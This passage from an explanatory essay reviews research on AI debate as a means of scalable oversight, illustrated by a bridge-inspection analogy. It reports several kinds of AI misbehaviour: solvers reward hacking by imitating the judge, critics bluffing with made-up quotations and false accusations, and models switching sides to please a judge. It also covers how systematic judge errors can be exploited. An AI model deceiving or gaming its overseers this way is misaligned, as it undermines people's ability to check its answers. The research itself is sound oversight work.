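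Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. The judges who had benefited reached the same verdict 94 to 99 percent of the time whether they saw a full debate or only the proposed answer and the critic's first opinion. Several earlier results agree. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and Arnesen and colleagues found that judges did equally well with one turn or two. Khan and colleagues found that letting human judges ask questions during the debate didn't make them more accurate. If Holt's first objection points to something the official can check, Reyes's reply may not matter much.

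On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a second proposer that defended a separate answer. One judge's score didn't clearly change, and the other's fell by 5.6 points, so the critic didn't help just by giving the judge more to read.

How much the critic helped depended heavily on the judge. When the researchers replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with a model as strong as the debaters, the judge's score rose from 69 to 81 with a single adviser but only from 83 to 84 with debate, so the gain from debate shrank from 14 points to about 3. Giving the original judge simpler instructions cut the gain to about 7 points, again because the judge did better without a critic. Part of the critic's apparent value had therefore come from making up for poor instructions. The strongest models in these experiments date from early 2026. Newer models are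 stronger, but they will make debate more useful only if critics improve faster than judges.

### Training models to win

Apart from Arnesen and colleagues, the researchers described so far took models that were already trained and told them to debate. Irving and colleagues had wanted to train models by rewarding them for winning debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with competition mathematics. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used a smaller one, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and didn't change during training.

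In the simplest version, the model wrote a solution and the judge gave eight separate verdicts on it. The model's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and training made highly rewarded behaviour more common. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that read the solution and argued against it. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solution, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

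Without a critic, the solver learned to game the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, it was inserting comments that imitated the judge in about 90 percent of its solutions. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with a critic and 72.6 percent without one. A solver trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap. The gain was only about two points, but accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters most for questions without known answers, because nobody could tell when accuracy had started to fall and stop the training in time.

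The researchers also let the solver reply to the critic, which gave no advantage with the usual judge. They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written assessment to fewer than 50 words. With this weaker judge, the reply improved both the judge's reliability and the solver's accuracy. The solver's accuracy came close to what it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. A judge may need to hear Reyes's answer to Holt's objection only when the judge can't check the objection independently.

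### What the critics learned

The critics pointed out real gaps in the solutions, but they also learned to quibble about the wording of questions, for example by asking whether a number had to be real. They mostly bluffed against the weakened judge, making up quotations from the solution, falsely accusing the solver of misreading the question, and putting their accusations in bold type and capital letters. When the solver could reply, it started using bold type and capitals too.

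Telling the critic to be honest made no lasting difference. Critics told to confirm correct solutions often did so early in training, but by the end they rarely conceded and behaved just like critics told to attack, because the reward for winning outweighed the instruction. The same pressure could also favour the truth. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, since correct solutions were easier to defend, though this also happened without a critic.

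Length was an even bigger problem. In early trials without a word limit, critics wrote more and more and soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post with the same title as the paper that the solver's accuracy collapsed as a result. Limiting critics to 50 to 150 words fixed this, but may stop them from explaining subtle mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that training through debate will teach unrestricted critics to game the judge. They report that a similar project by Wells and colleagues (2026) improved the solver's accuracy but produced critics that exploited the judge with spurious objections.

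Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't consider a lying critic a failure in itself. The critic's job is to attack all solutions as hard as possible, even correct ones. After training, they discard the critic and keep only the solver's first answer. That makes sense for a developer who wants a solver whose answers survive any attack. It doesn't help an official who has to judge a single debate, because a quotation made up by Holt can mislead the official as easily as one made up by Reyes.

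In another test, the researchers gave critics a fixed set of solutions and used the correct answers to reward them. Critics that only had to say whether each solution was right learned to do so accurately, but those that had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critics to learn from its verdicts. For an official, finding a more knowledgeable critic than Holt might therefore not help much.

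### Do models argue better for what they believe?

Most of these experiments counted a debater as right if it had the answer the researchers had marked as correct, whatever the model believed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied belief separately, using moral dilemmas and matters of opinion with no agreed answer. They asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and then in different words. They kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs.

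All four models won more often when they argued for what they believed. This seems to support Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own leanings may also explain it. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same side of a question about 85 percent of the time no matter which models were debating, which suggests that it often favored one side regardless of the debaters. If it shared most of the debaters' beliefs, they would have won more often on those sides even if they had argued equally well on both. Consistent with this explanation, another model, GPT-5-chat, rated the arguments against the debaters' beliefs as clearer and more relevant in a separate comparison. Because the questions had no correct answers, the experiment also can't show whether sincere debaters make judges more accurate.

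Before some debates, the researchers described a judge who probably disagreed with the model and asked the model to choose a side to defend. Models often switched from the side they believed to the judge's side, but they rarely argued against their beliefs without such a description. Two of the four switched more often when they would be the only adviser. This is a problem for the idea that a single adviser who can choose freely will give an honest opinion. Reyes might tell the official that the bridge is safe because the official obviously wants to hear it.

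### As the gap in ability grows

Debate is meant for experts who know much more than the judge, so it matters how well it works as that gap grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess. A 400-point difference means the stronger side should win about 10 times in 11. The researchers compared each model's general rating, which came from people's votes on chatbot answers, with its skill as a debater and as a judge.

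Engels and colleagues found that, on a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no more successful as debaters. They found a similar pattern on two other sets, but on a fourth neither skill changed much with rating. They consider the pattern promising because it suggests that a good judge could cope with very capable debaters.

Their estimate for large gaps is much less promising. They calculated how well a trusted model could oversee one with a general rating 400 points higher, possibly in stages, with each newly approved model overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every stage has to succeed, so two stages that each work 90 percent of the time would both work 81 percent of the time. With the best number of stages, debate succeeded 51.7 percent of the time, while three other kinds of oversight, such as searching a program for deliberately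 hidden flaws, succeeded between 9 and 14 percent of the time. This comparison overstates debate's advantage, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never succeeds in the other three. Debate was only 1.7 percentage points better than guessing, and its success rate moved closer to 50 percent as the gap grew.

The figure is extrapolated from fitted lines, not measured in actual debates across a 400-point gap. The debaters also had not been trained to persuade a particular judge. The critics in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiments had been, and they got better at persuading the judge while the judge got no better at resisting them.

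## What if the judge makes predictable mistakes?

A judge who never improves will keep making the same mistakes, and debaters who face that judge often enough can learn what they are. The proofs about checking a single step don't cover this problem because they define the judge's answer to the last small question as correct. A real judge will get some of those questions wrong, and the harm depends heavily on who chooses the question.

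### Two kinds of 2 percent

Suppose the official correctly answers 98 percent of small questions about bridges, such as whether the bolt in a photograph is sound. If the other 2 percent are random slips, an official who looks at every photograph three separate times and goes with the majority answer will be wrong only about 0.1 percent of the time.

Now suppose the official always gets the same 2 percent of bolts wrong, because fresh paint over rust looks like sound steel. Looking at one of these bolts three times produces the same wrong answer each time. If the debate ended on a random bolt, the official would still decide wrongly only 2 percent of the time. But the debaters choose the bolt, and if Reyes can always end the debate on a freshly painted one, the official will be wrong every time.

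Reyes doesn't need much freedom to do this. Suppose there are 100 ways to defend the false conclusion, each ending on a different question, and each question independently has a 2 percent chance of being one the official gets wrong. The chance that at least one works is 87 percent (1 − 0.98^100). Holt can reduce that chance by choosing which part of Reyes's argument to attack. If every argument had two false parts, Reyes would need an argument in which the official would misjudge both, and the chance of finding one would be about 4 percent. But if both parts concern painted bolts, the official will misjudge both, and Holt's choice makes no difference.

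An official's average accuracy can therefore be a poor measure of how easy the official is to fool. Kovařík and Carey propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of the most persuasive answer. A design that relies on an official who judges 98 percent of bolts correctly scores badly on that measure if the most persuasive case for a dangerous bridge ends on a painted bolt.

Debaters can find such weaknesses through training alone. The critics trained by Kenton and colleagues learned that the judge favoured longer criticism. But an opponent can also protect the judge. When the solver trained without a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct answers declined steadily. It stayed stable for much longer when the solver trained with a critic under a word limit.

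### Letting the opponent overrule the judge

An official who knows that paint is misleading can ask someone to scrape it off. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, considers the case where nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong. He assumes only that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ. He wants an assumption that is plausible in advance, testable by experiment, and usable in proofs.

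His proposed rule lets the debater who attacks a claim overrule some of the judge's answers. The attacker has to commit to a test for which questions to overrule, and the test may select at most a fraction ε of the questions. With a limit of 1 percent, Holt might overrule the official on every photograph taken at dusk, and Reyes would have to show that the bridge is safe without those photographs. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, the side making a claim could win exactly when it had an argument that held no matter which answers were wrong, up to that limit. Reyes could still win with several independent kinds of evidence, but a true claim that rested on one photograph would lose.

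A list of every question to overrule would be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the attacking AI system at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up. Resetting the copy after every answer keeps it from changing its policy during the debate. The judge can also test it on random questions to check that it doesn't overrule too many. Irving admits that the copy might have to work out a great deal in advance.

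He also points out that everything depends on which questions μ includes. Even if only 1 percent of ordinary inspection photographs mislead the official, debaters trained to win may come to use almost only those, and the official could then be wrong about most of the photographs in debates. Researchers can see which questions trained debaters bring up, but they still have to assume that the judge gets most of those right.

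In a comment on Irving's post, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε for questions that have no known answers. Testing is easy when the answers are known, since an official with a 1 percent error rate would have only about a 5 percent chance of getting 300 random questions right. But people want to use debate on questions whose answers nobody can check. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and more time can sometimes produce better answers to compare with the judge's. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. He conceded that this "isn't amazing", and it sets the tolerance for error without measuring how often people err.

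Dai's other objection was that the attacker could overrule exactly the answers that matter. In Dai's analogy, the debaters disagree about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. The attacker could overrule every answer relevant to that program, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the answers about all possible programs. Holt could similarly overrule the official on every photograph of this one bridge and stay far below 1 percent of all bridge photographs. Reyes would then have no photograph of the bridge to rely on. The official could prevent this by applying the limit to photographs of this bridge alone. But the official would then have to be right on 99 percent of those photographs, and a low error rate on bridges in general wouldn't guarantee that.

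Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under someone's influence. Tiredness mostly produces scattered errors, while manipulation pushes errors in a direction the manipulator chose. *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes systematic human error, which it attributes partly to limited attention, prior beliefs and moral blind spots.

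### Detective stories with known culprits

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a manipulative style could sway human judges when the facts stayed the same. The researchers had AI models debate four detective stories and told them not to invent facts. One debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both knew the whole story. Each debater set the scene, argued and then gave a rebuttal.

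The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals using one of four manipulations: anchoring, which relies on people's tendency to judge later information by what they heard first; extra length; professional-sounding jargon; and logical fallacies, such as pretending that there are only two possibilities. They applied each manipulation equally often to the right side and the wrong side. With the four plain debates, this made 68 debates. After exclusions, there were 369 participants. Each had read one debate and named a culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for being right.

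People chose the first speaker's suspect 67 percent of the time when the first speaker was the manipulative one, and 50 percent when the second speaker was. Half of that difference is roughly the average shift towards the manipulative side, which Liu and colleagues estimated at 8.6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Extra length had an estimated effect of 11.1 points, anchoring 9.2, jargon 7.2 and fallacies 7.1. None of these four effects was statistically significant alone, since only a fraction of the participants saw each tactic, and the experiment couldn't show that any tactic worked better than the others.

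These manipulations are symmetric weapons in Alexander's sense, because they helped whichever side used them. The effects might cancel out if Reyes and Holt both used them, but if only Reyes did, a shift of this size would reduce an official's accuracy from 60 percent to about 51. Holt could match Reyes's length or jargon, but couldn't answer a fallacy with another fallacy and remain honest.

Two features of the experiment probably made the manipulations look stronger than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues first showed each altered debate to six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the manipulative side and none moved away. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the plain version, so the opponent never responded to the manipulation. In a live debate, Holt could have told the official that Reyes's two options weren't the only ones.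 But the debaters followed general instructions and knew nothing about the person reading, so debaters trained against a particular judge might manipulate that judge more effectively.

Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified the manipulative side when asked afterwards. Those who did had chosen that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Recognising a manipulation may help people resist it, but participants answered this question after giving their verdicts, so those who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

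Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the person accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when that person spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so the culprit may have been easier to spot in the two stories where the accuser went first. Running each debate in both orders would have separated these explanations.

Participants whose written comments focused on physical evidence, rather than on motive, for example, were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others who commented. Liu and colleagues suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, but they haven't tested whether that would help.

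### Judges who have already made up their minds

Prior beliefs can also cause predictable mistakes, and debate has had some success here. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate made judges more accurate while a single adviser didn't, even though about half the judges had begun with a false general belief. The study included 507 human judges across five experiments. In one experiment, judges read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which wasn't reliably better than guessing. Debate may also improve judges' answers to related questions, but the evidence for this is weak.

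*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on Covid-19, a subject on which people had stronger views. Of the 68 participants, all recruited in the United States, half had mainstream beliefs about Covid-19 and half had sceptical ones. They judged specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. The AI model GPT-4o played both debaters, and also the single adviser, who defended the wrong answer about half the time. There were 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with the single adviser.

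| Judges' beliefs | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate. The sceptics' final scores with debate and with the single adviser were close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

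When advisers contradicted the judge's first answer, those with the right answer corrected 75 percent of the judges who had started out wrong, and those with the wrong answer misled 51 percent of the judges who had started out right. But more judges had started out right, so about 62 answers changed from wrong to right and about 71 from right to wrong, which helps explain why a single adviser didn't help overall.

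Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs than at removing confident false ones. Judges who began at least 70 percent confident in a wrong answer changed it in only a third of debates. With a single adviser, they changed it 42 percent of the time, though the difference could be due to chance. If Reyes knew which false belief the official held most firmly, Reyes could build the whole case on it and expect to win about twice as often as Holt.

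Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges the beliefs and backgrounds of their human participants. These judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew about the judge's background and 77.3 percent when they didn't. This is mildly reassuring, but both debaters had the information, and neither had trained to exploit it.

Respect for an expert can also lead judges to make predictable mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked people difficult questions about subjects such as law and surgery, showed them GPT-4's answers, and let them do research online. They became more confident in the model's answers even when the answers were wrong. In an earlier experiment, a weaker model working alone was right 75 percent of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69 percent of the time, or 73 percent if they also read a short argument for each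 side. They would have done at least as well by always agreeing with the model, but they would then have repeated all its mistakes. Recchia and colleagues didn't test debates with several turns.

AI judges responded to debate less consistently than people did in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent after debate, while that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0, which could be chance. The researchers told some judges to hold a true or false belief about the topic. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5 to 20.2 percent after debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1 to 8.1. The judges were told to stay in character but to change their minds for a good enough reason, so some of these results may reflect how a model balanced the two instructions.

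The human results of Carro and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues are compatible, because debate can make judges more accurate on average and still leave them open to exploitation. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debaters defended assigned statements without knowing what the judge believed. The researchers say their results therefore concern the average case, not the worst one. Suppose test debates raise an official's accuracy from 50 to 70 percent, but the official always believes whoever uses jargon about metal fatigue. The official will remain 70 percent accurate while few misleading debaters know this, but may do worse than a coin toss once they all do. Estimating how an official would fare against Reyes would require test debaters who try to find the official's weaknesses.

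### More than one judge

If one judge has blind spots, several judges might compensate for each other. A majority of seven independent judges who are each right 60 percent of the time will be right about 71 percent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time.

A panel can even do worse than one judge. Suppose half of all disputes are straightforward, and each judge has a 90 percent chance of getting them right. The other half are misleading, and each judge has only a 30 percent chance of getting those right. A single judge is right 60 percent of the time overall.

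| Disputes | One judge | Majority of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 90% | 99.7% |
| Misleading | 30% | 13% |
| Half of each | 60% | 56% |

The panel strengthens the judges' shared tendency, whether it is right or wrong. If Reyes can make any dispute misleading, the official should prefer a single judge to this panel.

Panels are more useful when their members have different blind spots. In the earlier example, Reyes had 100 ways to argue and an 87 percent chance of finding one that ended on a question the official would get wrong. If three judges each got an unrelated 2 percent of questions wrong, Reyes would need a question that misled at least two of them, and the chance of finding one would fall to about 11 percent. If painted bolts fooled all three judges, the chance would still be 87 percent. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues,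 who recommend diverse juries for a similar reason.

Carro and colleagues tested panels by combining the verdicts of people who had read the same kind of debate. Majority votes were right 43.1 percent of the time before debate and 62.5 percent after it. Votes that gave more weight to confident judges were right 45.8 percent of the time before debate and 65.3 percent after it, the best result of any procedure they tried with people. But individually, these judges were already right about 61 percent of the time after debate, so majority voting added only about one point and weighted voting about four. Both gains are too small for an experiment of this size to establish.

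Weighting by confidence makes sense if confident judges are right more often, and here they were. Those who were at least 75 percent confident after a debate were right 74 percent of the time. But a debater who could make judges confidently wrong would gain extra votes under this rule. Rahman and colleagues' judges were overconfident even after debates, especially when more than 80 percent sure.

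Discussion didn't make people much more accurate. In groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator, accuracy was 63.0 percent after the debate and 62.2 percent after a discussion. When people instead deliberated with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues used AI judges to examine discussion more closely. They built panels of three or seven judges and instructed either nearly half or just over half of the members to hold a false belief. Some panels consisted entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while others mixed several models that had been given different backgrounds. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion.

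| Panel | Minority judges who were right | Minority judges who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three, uniform | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven, uniform | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three, diverse | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven, diverse | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In uniform panels, judges in the minority gave way more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even though those who were right had been more confident on average. After an adjustment for confidence, this difference could be due to chance. In diverse panels the pattern reversed, and the reversal was statistically clear for panels of seven but not for panels of three.

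Requiring uniform panels of three to reach a consensus reduced their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. More than half of minority judges changed their answers under this requirement, compared with about a quarter when they were free to disagree. An official who consults two colleagues would therefore do well to collect their written verdicts before anyone speaks, and not to require them to agree.

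Adding judges of the same kind didn't help. Uniform panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three, whether they voted or talked. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse panels of seven from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, while uniform panels of the same size fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent. The diverse panels differed in both their models and the backgrounds the researchers had given them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels.
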